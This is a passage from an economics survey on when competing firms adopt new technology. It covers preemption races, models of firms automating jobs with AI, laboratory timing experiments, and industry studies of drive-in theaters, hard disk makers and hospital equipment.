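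Firms may also be unsure about the technology's value to their rivals. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied preemption between firms that privately observe their own payoffs, as when each keeps its research progress secret, and found that secrecy makes firms slower to reveal their innovations. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) examined how disclosure affects such races when firms investigate the same risky project. A rival that has not invested may have privately found bad news, so the first firm to invest may be the one that knows least about the project's problems. Firms guard against this by gathering more evidence before they invest. Publishing negative results would remove that reason for delay.

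Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler mention a 2011 model by Bobtcheff and Mariotti in which a firm does not know whether it has a competitor. Such a firm might adopt early to beat a rival that does not exist.

### When going second pays

Racing makes sense only if the leader does better than the follower. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini described a market in which the follower can do better, because the product keeps improving while a firm develops it. One firm launches a basic version early and is the only seller for a time. The other continues development, launches a better version later and earns more in total. Neither firm tries to preempt the other, so racing does not erode the profit from being the only seller. The early firm would rather be second, but launching early is its best choice given that its rival will wait.

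A follower can also benefit by learning from the leader's installation. Suppose that in the two-firm example, with a lone-adopter profit of 10, the second firm avoids the first one's mistakes and so pays 20 percent less for its equipment. If the firms race, the first adoption comes in year 5.2 instead of year 4.3. Once the saving exceeds about 39 percent, leading is never more profitable than following, so the firms have no reason to race.

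If the second firm saves 50 percent, it can afford to follow an early adopter in year 12.0 rather than year 19.0. The leader therefore has less time alone with the technology, despite having paid full price. Each firm wants the other to go first, and a firm that gives in and goes first does best to adopt in year 30.0. The follower's discount turns a rush to adopt into a wait of almost three decades, even though the technology and the profits from using it are unchanged.

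Large savings of this kind weaken the claim that competition forces firms to adopt early. A firm that can hire a leader's former staff, buy a finished product from the same supplier or read about the leader's failures has less reason to hurry than one would expect from its profit forecasts alone.

### Matching rivals without racing

Firms can have reasons to follow one another even when nobody gains by being first. For example, an automated ordering system may become more useful as more suppliers and customers connect to similar systems. Each firm's benefit from adopting then depends on how widely others adopt.

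Baumann and co-authors (2026) use a model of this kind, which they take from Angeletos and Pavan, to interpret a field experiment that told firms what their competitors were doing. In the model, firms choose at the same time how much to adopt. Each weighs its own information about the technology against its forecast of what the others will do. In its simplest form, the rule is:

*adoption = (1 − w) × own estimate of the best level + w × forecast of average adoption*

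The best level is what a firm would choose if other firms did not matter, and the weight *w* measures how much they do. Adoption decisions are strategic complements if *w* is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If *w* is zero, the firm ignores its rivals.

Suppose a firm thinks it would be best to automate 40 percent of its tasks and expects its competitors to automate 40 percent on average. It then learns that they plan to automate 60 percent. If the weight it puts on their automation is 0.5, it raises its own level to 50 percent, and if the weight is −0.5, it cuts its level to 30 percent.

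A mistaken belief does not sustain itself in this model as long as *w* is below 1. Suppose every firm thinks 40 percent is best but expects the others to choose 60 percent. With a weight of 0.5, they all choose 50 percent. If they keep revising their choices after seeing what the others did, they choose 45 percent, then 42.5 percent, and eventually 40 percent. In the "matching" game between the two newspapers, by contrast, expecting each other to buy presses was enough to make both buy them. A market has two possible outcomes only if complementarity is strong, and weaker complementarity only amplifies the effect of a false belief.

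The amplification can still be large when firms share a source of information. Suppose each firm has its own estimate of the best level and also reads an industry report that is, as far as anyone knows, equally reliable. The report is 30 percentage points too high. If firms don't care about each other's choices, they give the report half the weight, and adoption ends up 15 points too high. If *w* is 0.5, they give the report two-thirds of the weight because they know their competitors are reading it too, and the error grows to 20 points. If *w* is 0.8, the error is 25 points. A firm can suspect that a report exaggerates the value of a technology and still follow it closely, because the report is a good guide to what others will do.

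News that competitors are adopting more can raise both the forecast and the firm's own estimate in this formula. To measure *w*, a researcher must therefore find out how much the firm's opinion of the technology changed.

### When automation pays whatever rivals do

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, describes firms that automate too much for their own good even though they have no mistaken beliefs about each other. This happens because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings in wages, but the loss from the worker's reduced spending is spread across many firms.

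Suppose a sector has ten identical firms. Employing a worker costs 100 and AI to do the same job costs 60, so automating the job saves 40. The displaced worker spends 50 less on the sector's products, and this loss falls equally on the ten firms. The firm that automated loses 5 in sales, so it gains 35 overall. The other nine lose 45 between them.

The table shows how a firm's profit changes if each firm has one job that it could automate.

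| | The nine rivals keep their workers | The nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its worker | 0 | −45 |
| The firm automates | +35 | −10 |

Automating makes the firm 35 better off in both columns, so it is a dominant strategy, as in the newspapers' "buying regardless" case. All ten firms automate, whatever they expect the others to do, and each ends up 10 worse off than if none had automated.

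Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, but firms get no reward for being first, and none acts sooner because a rival might act, so it lacks the features of a preemption race.

With *N* firms, each bears 1/*N* of the sales lost through its own automation, so the problem gets worse as the number of competitors grows. A single firm would bear the whole loss of 50, which is more than the saving of 40, so it would keep its worker. With two firms, each would bear only 25 and would automate.

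The full model also includes the cost of fitting AI into a firm's operations, which rises as the firm automates more tasks, so firms automate only some of them. In one illustration, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers replace 30 percent of their lost income. In this case, with many competing firms and integration costs high enough to prevent full automation, firms automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

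### Why the model favors a tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on other firms. In the ten-firm example, the tax would be 45. Automating a job would then save the firm 40 but cost it 5 in sales and 45 in tax, so the firm would keep the worker.

Other policies do less because they don't change a firm's incentive to automate. A tax on profits takes the same share of a firm's profit whether or not it automates, and a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone, raises its sales by the same amount either way. Retraining and profit-sharing help partially because they restore some of the lost spending.

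A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm could gain 35 by breaking it. An agreement among only some of the firms might not even be worth making. If five of the ten firms decided jointly, their combined lost sales would be 25 for each job, less than the saving of 40, so they would choose to automate.

The tax has practical problems too. The government would need to measure automation within firms, and a country that acted alone might drive the work abroad.

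Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, reads the argument as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition coerces firms into actions that are rational for each firm but damage the economy they all depend on. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, accepts the case for an automation tax but disagrees with the paper's treatment of basic income. He would let firms avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

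### Where the lost spending goes

The layoff trap depends on wages leaving the sector and not returning as spending. If displaced workers soon found jobs that paid as well, there would be no loss for firms to ignore. If their new jobs paid better, each firm's automation would benefit the others, and firms would automate too little.

The harm to firms also depends on how much spending is lost. In the ten-firm example, if new jobs restore half of the lost spending, each automated job costs the sector 25 instead of 50. Automating is still a dominant strategy, but now each firm ends up 15 better off when all of them do it. Where integration costs rise with each task, any lasting loss of spending leads firms to automate too much, though a small loss leads to only a small excess. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the loss to be substantial because workers displaced in the past suffered large and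 persistent falls in earnings.

Owners could also replace the lost demand by spending their extra profits in the same sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that they would, because wealthy people save more of any extra income or spend it on luxuries. But if owners save more, interest rates should fall, which encourages other people to borrow and spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions this would replace the lost demand and remove the efficiency case for their tax. The case still holds if interest rates are already close to zero, or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings.

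Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study interest rates in a model of a whole economy. Workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save a growing share of their income as they get richer. When AI makes more tasks automatable, income shifts from workers to owners. If the central bank does nothing, demand falls, firms invest less and the economy slumps despite higher productivity. Firms' combined profits can then fall, even though each firm automates to raise its own.

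If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom. Investment rises first, and over time workers also consume more, because the growth in output outweighs the fall in their share of it. But this policy raises inflation in the short run, and later the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero, lower than the central bank can set it. Fornaro and Wolf, who do not predict a slump, suggest subsidizing employment or cutting taxes on labor to help with both problems.

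Their results suggest that the layoff trap is more a risk under particular conditions than a general consequence of competition. A national policy may still leave individual towns or industries short of customers, since the new spending can go elsewhere. In either model, though, the trap does not arise from what firms expect of each other. Fornaro and Wolf assume that capital is cheap enough for firms to automate every task they can.

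### A version in which expectations matter

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, respond to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas with a model that also links wages to customers' spending but gives expectations a central role. They consider service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that can pay for AI per use. An automated firm has low fixed costs, so it can survive in a small market. A firm that keeps a full team to work with AI must meet a large payroll every month, but it earns more from each additional customer because people can check and tailor the work.

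Suppose a full team costs 100 and automation would save 80 of that. Customers from outside the area spend 100 in the local market, and local workers spend 80 percent of their wages there, so the market is worth 180 if all firms keep their teams and 116 if all automate. For each dollar of market size, a firm earns 75 cents before payroll with a full team and 25 cents if it automates. These invented figures give the following profits.

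| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | 35 | −13 |
| The firm automates | 25 | 9 |

A firm now does best by copying the others. If they keep their teams, the market is large enough to support the firm's own team, but if they automate, the firm can't cover its payroll. Both outcomes are equilibria, and every firm earns almost four times as much in the one with full teams. Keeping the team is more profitable than automating when more than about 69 percent of firms have full teams, and less profitable below that share.

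The example holds wages fixed. If wages fall as firms automate, keeping a team gets cheaper, which works against the feedback, but workers also have less to spend. Banerjee and Wang find that two equilibria can still exist when the effect on spending is strong enough, though under a narrower range of conditions.

A firm that gets only occasional chances to reorganize has to look ahead. Suppose each firm gets a chance about once every two years, discounts future profits at 10 percent a year and pays nothing to switch. All firms currently have full teams, so keeping them is more profitable today. But a firm that expects every other firm to automate at its next chance will automate too, because otherwise it may be stuck with a full payroll in a shrinking market. If all firms expect this, they all automate and the expectation comes true. With the same technology, customers and starting workforce,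 a shared expectation that firms will keep their teams would also come true.

This is anticipation in a strict sense, since the first firms lay off staff before they have lost any sales. Each firm wants to avoid being left with high costs after its rivals have acted, but this is not preemption because it gains nothing by acting before them.

When profitability also changes at random, the model can predict a single outcome. Banerjee and Wang show that if these changes and the obstacles to reorganizing are very small, firms keep their teams when the tipping point is below one half and automate when it is above. In the example, the tipping point is 69 percent, so firms would automate even though every firm would prefer that they all keep their teams. Better AI raises the tipping point, so it can lead firms to automate while full teams are still viable.

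The result holds only if a full team earns more from an additional customer than an automated service does. If AI closes that gap, automation becomes a dominant strategy, as it is in the layoff trap. In an illustration using American data on professional services, Banerjee and Wang find that firms keep their teams when AI needs much or moderate supervision, and all automate when it needs very little. Between those levels, either outcome is possible.

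The two models also imply different policies. A credible assurance about rivals' plans could keep firms at the better equilibrium if they are copying each other, but not if automating is each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do. Banerjee and Wang argue that once most firms have automated, a tax or subsidy at the margin may not bring the teams back, and the government may need to support firms until enough of them have rebuilt their teams.

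We can't tell the two models apart from layoff figures alone, because in both of them every firm in a sector can automate and earn less as a result. A better test would change what firms believe about their competitors without changing their costs or their opinion of the technology. Some firms would change their plans in response, but only in the copying model.

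## Laboratory experiments on investing first

When a newspaper publisher buys a press, researchers can't observe when it would have bought one without a rival paper in town. In a laboratory, the same person can face the same kind of investment dozens of times, sometimes alone and sometimes against competitors. Experimenters can therefore observe how long people wait without rivals, instead of estimating it from a model. If people invest earlier when they have rivals, the difference measures the effect of preemption.

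### One opportunity and three investors

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) reports an experiment of this kind with 72 undergraduates in Santa Cruz, California. In each round, a player watched a line that showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50 and moved up or down by 3 percent five times a second, with rises slightly more likely than falls. A player could invest at any time by pressing the space bar, and then earned the current value minus a cost. The computer drew each player's cost at random between 50 and 80, and players did not know their rivals' costs. At every step, the opportunity also had a small chance of disappearing and leaving the player with nothing.

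The game resembles a mining case that Anderson and colleagues describe. Bolivia's El Mutún iron ore deposit was open to private investors from the 1980s, but for two decades it was too expensive to develop. Commodity prices then rose, and in late 2005 a Brazilian company took it ahead of rivals from China and India.

The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. The software formed new groups every round. In a group, the first to invest got the whole gain and the other two got nothing. Players did not find out who had invested until the round was over, so if they hurried during a round because of their rivals, it was because of what they expected those rivals to do. The opportunity lasted an average of 29 seconds for half of the students and 67 seconds for the other half, for whom it tended to grow more slowly.

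A player with a cost of 60 and no rivals does best to wait until the value reaches 90 in the short-lived version and 108 in the long-lived one. With two rivals, the player does best to invest when the value is slightly below 67 in both versions.

### Why the race resembles an auction

The prediction for groups comes from auction theory. Suppose three builders each submit a sealed bid for a job, and the lowest bid wins. A builder who bids higher earns more from winning but is less likely to win. An investor who waits for a higher value faces the same tradeoff.

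The table shows this choice for a player with a cost of 60 whose two rivals follow the equilibrium rule. It leaves out the chance that the opportunity disappears, which makes the best value slightly lower.

| Value at which the player invests | Margin over cost | Chance of being first | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 64 percent | 2.6 |
| 66.7 | 6.7 | 44 percent | 3.0 |
| 70 | 10 | 25 percent | 2.5 |

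The best value, 66.7, is the average cost of the lower-cost rival if both rivals have costs above 60. A player can assume this because a rival with a lower cost would invest first anyway. Under the same rule, the margin over cost falls by about one point for every three points of cost, from 10 for a player with a cost of 50 to zero for a player with a cost of 80.

### What the players did

Players in groups invested much earlier than solo players. They invested at a median value of about 66 or 67 in both versions, compared with about 80 for solo players in the short-lived version and 87 in the long-lived one. These medians correct for rounds that ended before a player acted. As predicted, the version affected when solo players invested but had no significant effect in groups, where a rival would usually take the investment long before its long-run prospects became important.

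The race to invest first used up most of the profit from waiting, but the player with the lowest cost still won about 80 percent of the time, and the player with the highest cost won less than 5 percent. When the player with the middle cost beat the one with the lowest, their costs typically differed by only 2.5 points.

These figures come from the 2008 working paper. The abstract of the published article, by Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), reports the same main results. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) studied the opposite kind of contest, in which each firm in an overcrowded market hopes that the other will leave first. Across 3,800 contests, the timing of students' exits also matched the theory's predictions surprisingly well.

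Even solo players mostly invested well before the value reached the level at which investing would have paid best, so impatience may explain some of the early investment in groups. Comparing the groups with the theoretical optimum for a solo investor, instead of with actual solo players, would therefore overstate the effect of rivals. Studies of real industries often have to use the theoretical optimum because they seldom observe the same firm without its competitors.

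### Margins that did not depend on cost and kept shrinking

Players departed most clearly from the theory by asking for roughly the same margin whatever their cost. In simulations against rivals who followed the theory, the best constant margin earned almost as much as the equilibrium strategy, falling short by less than one cent a round. Players with high costs also had little reason to calculate carefully, since anyone with a cost above 65 could expect to earn less than 7.5 cents a round. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to the rounds with more at stake, they found some evidence that margins fell with cost, as the theory predicted.

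Margins also shrank over the 25 rounds. A line fitted to the data falls from about 7 points to about 4.4 in the short-lived version, and from about 8 to about 2.7 in the long-lived one. The starting values are close to the equilibrium for players who all use constant margins. The best constant margin against the players' actual choices was 7.5, so by the end they were accepting smaller margins than their rivals' behavior justified.

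Margins seem to have shrunk mainly because players reacted to losing. After a rival beat them to a profitable investment, players cut their next margin by about 0.4 points for each point of profit they had missed. Winners who could have waited longer did not reliably raise theirs. This difference could intensify a race over time even if nobody's costs or prospects changed. The evidence is weak, though, because the statistical model explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how players adjusted.

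Players thus both anticipated losses and reacted to them. Margins were already low when the group rounds began, before players had lost to anyone, and losing then lowered their margins further.

Players may have kept investing early even after the competition ended. When players in the long-lived version went back to investing alone, their average value at investment was 79, compared with 96 in their first ten rounds. In the short-lived version, the average was about 81 both before and after the group rounds. Anderson and colleagues attribute the drop in the long-lived version to the group rounds, noting that players in a related experiment without rivals had learned to wait longer with practice.

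### Waiting without knowing who is ready

In the Santa Cruz game, everyone watched the same value line, but firms often learn about an opportunity at different times and can't be sure how far ahead the others are. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008), in *Clock Games*, studied this situation with 192 students in Berkeley, California. Their players sold an asset instead of adopting a technology, but they faced a similar trade-off between the gains from waiting and the risk of being late.

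Six traders each held an asset whose price rose by 2 percent every period, which lasted about half a second. At a random moment its true value stopped rising, but the price continued to climb. Each trader received a message that the price was above the true value, after a random delay of up to 90 periods. The first three traders to sell got the current price, and the other three got only the true value. A trader who had received the message therefore wanted to wait a little longer but still be among the first three to sell.

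In equilibrium, each trader waits a fixed time after the message and then sells. The wait is shorter if the messages arrive closer together, because traders can then guess more accurately when the others will sell. Brunnermeier and Morgan tested this by shortening the maximum delay to 50 periods in some sessions. In others, they kept it at 90 but let traders see each sale as it happened. Most sessions had 45 rounds, and the results below come from round 21 onward, when behavior had become more stable.

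| Periods | Messages within 90, sales hidden | Messages within 50, sales hidden | Messages within 90, sales visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait after the message | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| Observed wait, first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Observed wait, third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 | Not comparable |
| Predicted gap between first and second sales | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Observed gap between first and second sales | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |

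The observed waits exclude traders who had not sold when the round ended, and these were probably the most patient. Allowing for them, Brunnermeier and Morgan estimate average waits of about 17 periods when messages were spread over 90 periods and 11 when they were spread over 50. Traders waited less when they could better predict their rivals, but the difference was about 6 periods instead of the predicted 18.

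When sales were visible, the second sale came about two seconds after the first, compared with about twelve seconds when sales were hidden. This rush was partly a race for the two remaining places, but a trader who had not yet received a message could also infer from the first sale that the price had probably passed the true value. So even in a laboratory, a burst of activity after the first move can combine racing with learning. Making sales visible did not make the first seller move significantly sooner, although theory predicted it would.

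Traders sometimes sold early for reasons the theory leaves out. In more than a tenth of the rounds with messages spread over 90 periods, three traders sold before the true value had stopped rising. Traders were more likely to sell before getting a message when the price had been rising for a long time, which suggests that some had a target price and sold once they reached it. A few sales were accidents. Traders in pilot sessions had listened for each other's mouse clicks, so Brunnermeier and Morgan had traders sell by moving the pointer into a box, and some moved it there by mistake. They removed the obvious mistakes.

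### How quickly players can respond

Joint waiting depends in theory on instant responses, but people at computers always have a reaction gap of a fraction of a second.

Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, found a way to remove the delay in players' reactions to each other in a simple timing game. As theory suggests, players behaved very differently when they could respond instantly than when the game proceeded in separate periods. When Calford and Oprea restored the delay, behavior depended on its length. Play approached the separate-period results when the delay was long and the instant-response results when it was very short. They attribute this to changes in how uncertain players were about each other's intentions.

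If firms behave in the same way, they could keep to an understanding to wait even if they took a few weeks to respond to each other, although strict theory rules this out.

### What the experimenters settled in advance

In the Santa Cruz game, the experimenters set the payoffs so that the first investor got the whole gain. In contrast, a newspaper that bought the second offset press in town still got sharper pictures. Anderson and colleagues suggest a version in which the first investor gets only a share of the gain, which would show how quickly the rush to invest weakens as the reward for being first shrinks.

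People do not always invest to keep a rival out. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, tested the idea that an established firm builds extra capacity to discourage a newcomer. In their experiment, the players acting as the established firm mostly kept the market to themselves without investing first. Perhaps the newcomers expected the established firm to stay, so it had nothing to gain from spending money to convince them.

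The Santa Cruz players also knew that they had exactly two rivals and what range of costs those rivals could have, whereas a firm often has to guess whether a competitor is considering the technology at all. Anderson and colleagues varied whether players had rivals but not what they believed about a given set of rivals, which researchers have tried to change in experiments with real firms. Because each round brought new opponents, players could not build the trust that might let them wait together. Anderson and colleagues expected pairs might try to collude, as they have in many other laboratory markets with two sellers.

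Finally, players could see what the investment was worth at every moment, so they had nothing to learn from watching a rival try it. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, model firms that investigate a market of unknown quality and can learn from each other's entry. At first the firms may rush to enter before each other, but later each prefers to let the other go first, so the first entry can come too early or too late. A firm that hurries into an unproven technology can also lose money, but the Santa Cruz software blocked any investment worth less than its cost, so students who rushed could only give up profit.

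## Industry records: hospitals, drive-in theaters, hard disks and robots

A hospital buys its first MRI scanner only once, so economists can't observe that purchase both with and without rivals, as they could with the students' investments in Santa Cruz. Instead, they use a model to calculate when the hospital would have bought the scanner without rivals. They estimate the profits and costs that best explain when firms actually adopted, then recalculate the adoption dates with one motive removed, such as preempting rivals.

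### Calculating a date that nobody observed

In the two-firm example, waiting a year saved a firm 20 percent of the equipment's current cost. If a firm without rivals buys when the cost has fallen to 30, the equipment is probably worth about 6 a year to it, since a larger gain would have justified buying earlier. If a similar firm with one rival buys at a cost of 65, a gain of 6 a year can't explain the timing, because waiting another year would have saved 13. A researcher may then attribute the earlier purchase to the rival. Actual studies apply this reasoning to many markets and allow for differences in population, income and other conditions.

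A rival can make a firm buy earlier through business stealing or through preemption. One way to separate the two effects is to solve the same game under different rules. This table shows the results for the two-firm example where a lone adopter's profit is 10.

| Who decides | First adoption | Second adoption |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of both firms | Year 16.1 | Never |
| Two rivals that fix their dates in advance | Year 12.0 | Year 19.0 |
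| Two rivals that can react to each other | Year 4.3 | Year 19.0 |

A single owner of both firms would wait until year 16.1 to adopt the technology at the first firm, because doing so reduces the other firm's profit by 2 a year. Separate owners ignore that loss, so business stealing moves the first adoption forward to year 12.0 and makes a second adoption worthwhile. Preemption then moves the first adoption forward to year 4.3.

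In Schmidt-Dengler's model of American hospitals, by contrast, competition substantially changed MRI adoption dates and the industry's total payoff, but mostly through business stealing. The model estimates the profits and costs of owning a scanner from differences between hospitals in adoption dates, competition and demand. By these estimates, hospitals hurried mainly to win patients from one another, and much less because they feared a neighbor would buy first.

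Competition seems to have mattered less when hospitals adopted drug-eluting stents, which hold an artery open and release medicine into it. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Karaca-Mandic, Town and Wilcock (2016) found that competition was a major reason physicians adopted the stents but only a minor one for hospitals. Hospitals may have been more cautious because they had to pay for the stents.

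### Rivals or shared conditions

These calculations go wrong if firms with rivals differ from firms without them in ways the researcher can't see. *The Role of Hospital and Market Characteristics in Invasive Cardiac Service Diffusion* examines how American hospitals added three heart procedures between 1996 and 2014. Hospitals were substantially more likely to add a procedure if their competitors were also adding new services. They were less likely to add a procedure that much of the nearby population could already get elsewhere, but this effect was weaker, so hospitals tended to duplicate each other's services.

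A growing number of heart patients in a city could also lead several hospitals to expand at once, which would look like an arms race. Insurance can have a similar effect. *Managed Care and Technology Adoption in Health Care* finds that MRI spread more slowly between 1983 and 1993 in areas where health maintenance organizations, insurers that limit members' use of care, had a larger market share. Hospitals in the same city deal with the same insurers, so they may all adopt early or all adopt late without reacting to each other.

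Shared conditions can also hide the effects of rivalry. A town with a lot of construction attracts many concrete plants and then attracts more, so a simple comparison of towns might suggest that existing plants encourage new ones to enter. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes a study of ready-mix concrete in which Collard-Wexler estimated that competitors discouraged entry far more strongly once he allowed for lasting differences between markets.

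A convincing test therefore needs a pattern that preemption would produce and shared conditions would not.

### Drive-in theaters and the middle-sized county

The best-developed test of this kind, *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (Gil, Houde and colleagues, 2024), tracks the opening of drive-in movie theaters in 2,713 American counties from 1945 to 1957. Only 40 drive-ins opened in the first three years, but more than 1,500 opened in 1950 and 1951. By 1957, at least one had opened in about three-quarters of the counties. Owners had good reasons to wait, since equipment was getting cheaper and more films were becoming available.

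The test relies on the idea that early entry can keep a rival out only in a market of intermediate size. Suppose a theater costs 8 to build today or 6 in a few years, and earns nothing in the meantime. The table gives invented lifetime profits before subtracting the cost of building.

| County | A lone theater earns | Two theaters earn | Best choice for an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 each | Never build |
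| Medium | 9 | 4 each | Build early if a rival might |
| Large | 18 | 8 each | Wait for the lower cost |

In the medium county, an owner who builds today makes 1, and the rival stays out because 4 would not cover even the lower cost. An owner who was sure of facing no rival would wait and make 3. But an owner who waits while the rival builds makes nothing, so the threat of a rival justifies building early. In the large county, a second theater will open whatever the first owner does, so building early wastes money. If preemption matters, early entry should therefore become more common as markets grow, then less common.

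Gil and colleagues needed a measure of market size that affected a theater's revenue but not the cost of building it. Population was unsuitable because land and labor may cost more in populous counties. They used the share of days with a high temperature between 25 and 35 degrees Celsius, because bad weather closed drive-ins and an owner could not easily use the land for anything else.

Early entry followed the predicted pattern. After allowing for population, income, car ownership and other differences, the chance that a county's first drive-in opened before 1950 rose with the share of warm days up to a share of about 47 percent, then fell. But the number of theaters a county eventually had kept rising with the share of warm days, which makes it less likely that the warmest counties were simply poor places for a drive-in.

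The decline among the warmest counties was modest, however. When Gil and colleagues divided the counties into five groups by their share of warm days, the hottest group was less likely to get an early theater than the second-hottest, but about as likely as the middle group. The decline was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A similar analysis of the years before the first theater opened gave weaker results. The average county had 34 percent warm days, so the evidence for a decline comes from a minority of unusually warm places, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

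### What preemption cost the theater owners

The test indicates that preemption occurred but doesn't measure how much it mattered. To estimate its effect, Gil and colleagues modeled construction as a game in which up to seven owners could build in each county, and fitted the model to the records. They then recomputed the outcome with each owner committing in advance to a probability of building in each period, regardless of what the others did. Under this rule, building early can't discourage rivals from building, so the difference between the two outcomes measures the effect of preemption.

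In the published version (2026), preemption increases early entry by up to 40 percent in mid-sized markets, raises entry costs by 5 percent and reduces firms' expected value by 1 percent. The 2021 working paper estimated an increase in early entry of up to 50 percent. In the 2024 draft, the effect on the number of theaters was about half as large in 1954–57 as in 1950–51 and close to zero in the model's final period, so preemption changed when theaters opened but had little effect on how many there eventually were.

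The 1 percent loss is much smaller than the loss in the two-firm example, where the race cost the firms about a quarter of their combined payoff. Gil and colleagues point out that some owners gain from preemption while others lose, and that these effects largely cancel out. In their model, each owner also has private reasons to build or wait, so no owner can be certain that a rival is about to build. As in Hendricks's model, where firms are also unsure about their rivals, this uncertainty probably prevents the race from using up most of the profit.

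The model fits worst in the years when preemption should matter most. It predicts about 230 drive-ins by the end of 1947, when only 40 had opened, and about 720 by the end of 1949, when there were fewer than 520. It also assumes that the technology improved at the same rate everywhere. If drive-ins became profitable sooner in some counties for local reasons, early openings there could be mistaken for preemption. Gil and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that owners bought screens and sound systems in a national market and distributors supplied films nationwide.

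Results from other local businesses are similar. In *The timing and location of entry in growing markets*, Bollinger, Doraszelski and colleagues (2024) modeled firms that choose both when and where to open. In their model, the threat of preemption leads firms to enter too soon and choose less extreme locations, and it reduces their profits. They found patterns consistent with the model among gas stations, restaurants and hotels in isolated markets.

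The firms in these studies, though, were deciding whether to enter a market. An established firm considering a new technology already has customers and products, which can be a reason to hold back.

### Hard disks and the cost of competing with oneself

In the 1980s, desktop computers used 5.25-inch hard disk drives. A 3.5-inch format replaced them in the 1990s, and companies that made only the older drives had disappeared by about 2000. Yet established manufacturers were slower than newcomers to adopt the smaller format. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used industry records from 1981 to 1998 to study why.

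Part of the answer is cannibalization, the sales that a company's new product takes from its old one. Suppose a 3.5-inch drive would bring in 10 a year, including 6 from customers who now buy the same company's 5.25-inch drives. The established company would gain only 4, while a newcomer would gain all 10. But an established company may want to move early to discourage newcomers, and it may be able to develop the new drive more cheaply.

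Igami's model includes all three considerations. Each year, established companies decide whether to leave the industry, carry on with the old product or add the new one, and newcomers decide whether to enter. The method finds the development costs that make the companies' actual choices most likely, given the profits from each option. According to the survey of dynamic games, the estimated costs were between $0.6 billion and $1.6 billion, roughly a year's research budget for a specialized manufacturer such as Seagate. They were lower for established companies than for newcomers, so higher costs can't explain the established companies' delay.

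To remove cannibalization, Igami imagined splitting every established manufacturer into two independent companies, one that kept the old drives and one that decided whether to make new ones. This shrank the gap in adoption between established companies and newcomers by 57 percent. To remove preemption, he assumed that established companies planned as if newcomers would not respond to how many established companies had already adopted the new format. In the long run, 38 percent fewer established companies then adopted it.

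Preemption was therefore a strong motive, but the firms' fear of competing with their own products was stronger. The same reasoning may apply to other companies that look slow or bureaucratic. In the 2011 draft, Igami suggested that cannibalization could account for much of what researchers had previously seen as organizational inertia.

This changes the prediction about which firms will adopt early. Genesove reasoned that the larger of two newspapers had more to lose from coming second, and so more reason to adopt early. But a newspaper that bought an offset press still sold the same newspaper, with better pictures. A firm with a large business in the old technology has more to protect from rivals, but it also has more to lose by adopting if the new technology replaces its old product.

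Changes in production methods do not raise this problem. In *Offshoring under Oligopoly* (2014), Igami studied hard disk manufacturers that moved their factories to low-cost countries. A company's incentive to move increased as more of its rivals moved, which makes these decisions strategic complements. A drive made more cheaply abroad is the same product, so moving does not take sales from the company's existing drives.

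The 38 percent figure for preemption depends on how Igami removed the motive. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* notes that it is hard to remove it while keeping everyone's beliefs consistent. In Igami's simulation, newcomers believe there are no established companies in the new format, so they may enter even when entry would lose money. Gil and colleagues avoided false beliefs by having theater owners commit in advance, but this also removed every other response to rivals. The 38 percent for hard disks and the 40 percent for drive-ins therefore measure different effects, although they are close.

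Competition does not always speed up technology. The survey also describes a model by Goettler and Gordon (2011) of the processor makers Intel and AMD. When they removed AMD from the model, Intel more than doubled its research spending, and processor speeds improved slightly faster. Without a rival, Intel still had to persuade people to replace working computers, and it could charge more when they did. But consumers were worse off because prices were 70 percent higher.

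### Whether hospitals without a robot lost patients

A firm has reason to fear a rival's adoption only if the rival would gain at its expense. Robotic surgery is a useful case because hospitals that bought the equipment gained mainly by attracting more patients. The da Vinci system, in which a surgeon sits at a console and controls robotic arms, became available in the United States in 2000. It cost about $2 million, and operations with it cost hospitals an average of 13 percent more than conventional keyhole surgery. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, paid no more for robotic operations than for conventional ones.

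Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021), in *Technology Adoption and Market Allocation*, studied prostate cancer patients at 2,261 hospitals from 1998 to 2015. They compared changes in patient numbers at hospitals that bought a robot with changes at hospitals that had not. They repeated the analysis for whole regions, where patients could less easily switch to a hospital outside the measured area. Their estimates, converted to percentages, are below.

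| Effect on Medicare patients | At a hospital that adopts | Across a region if all its hospitals adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer admissions | +80 percent | +32 percent |
| Surgical removals of the prostate | +99 percent | +40 percent |

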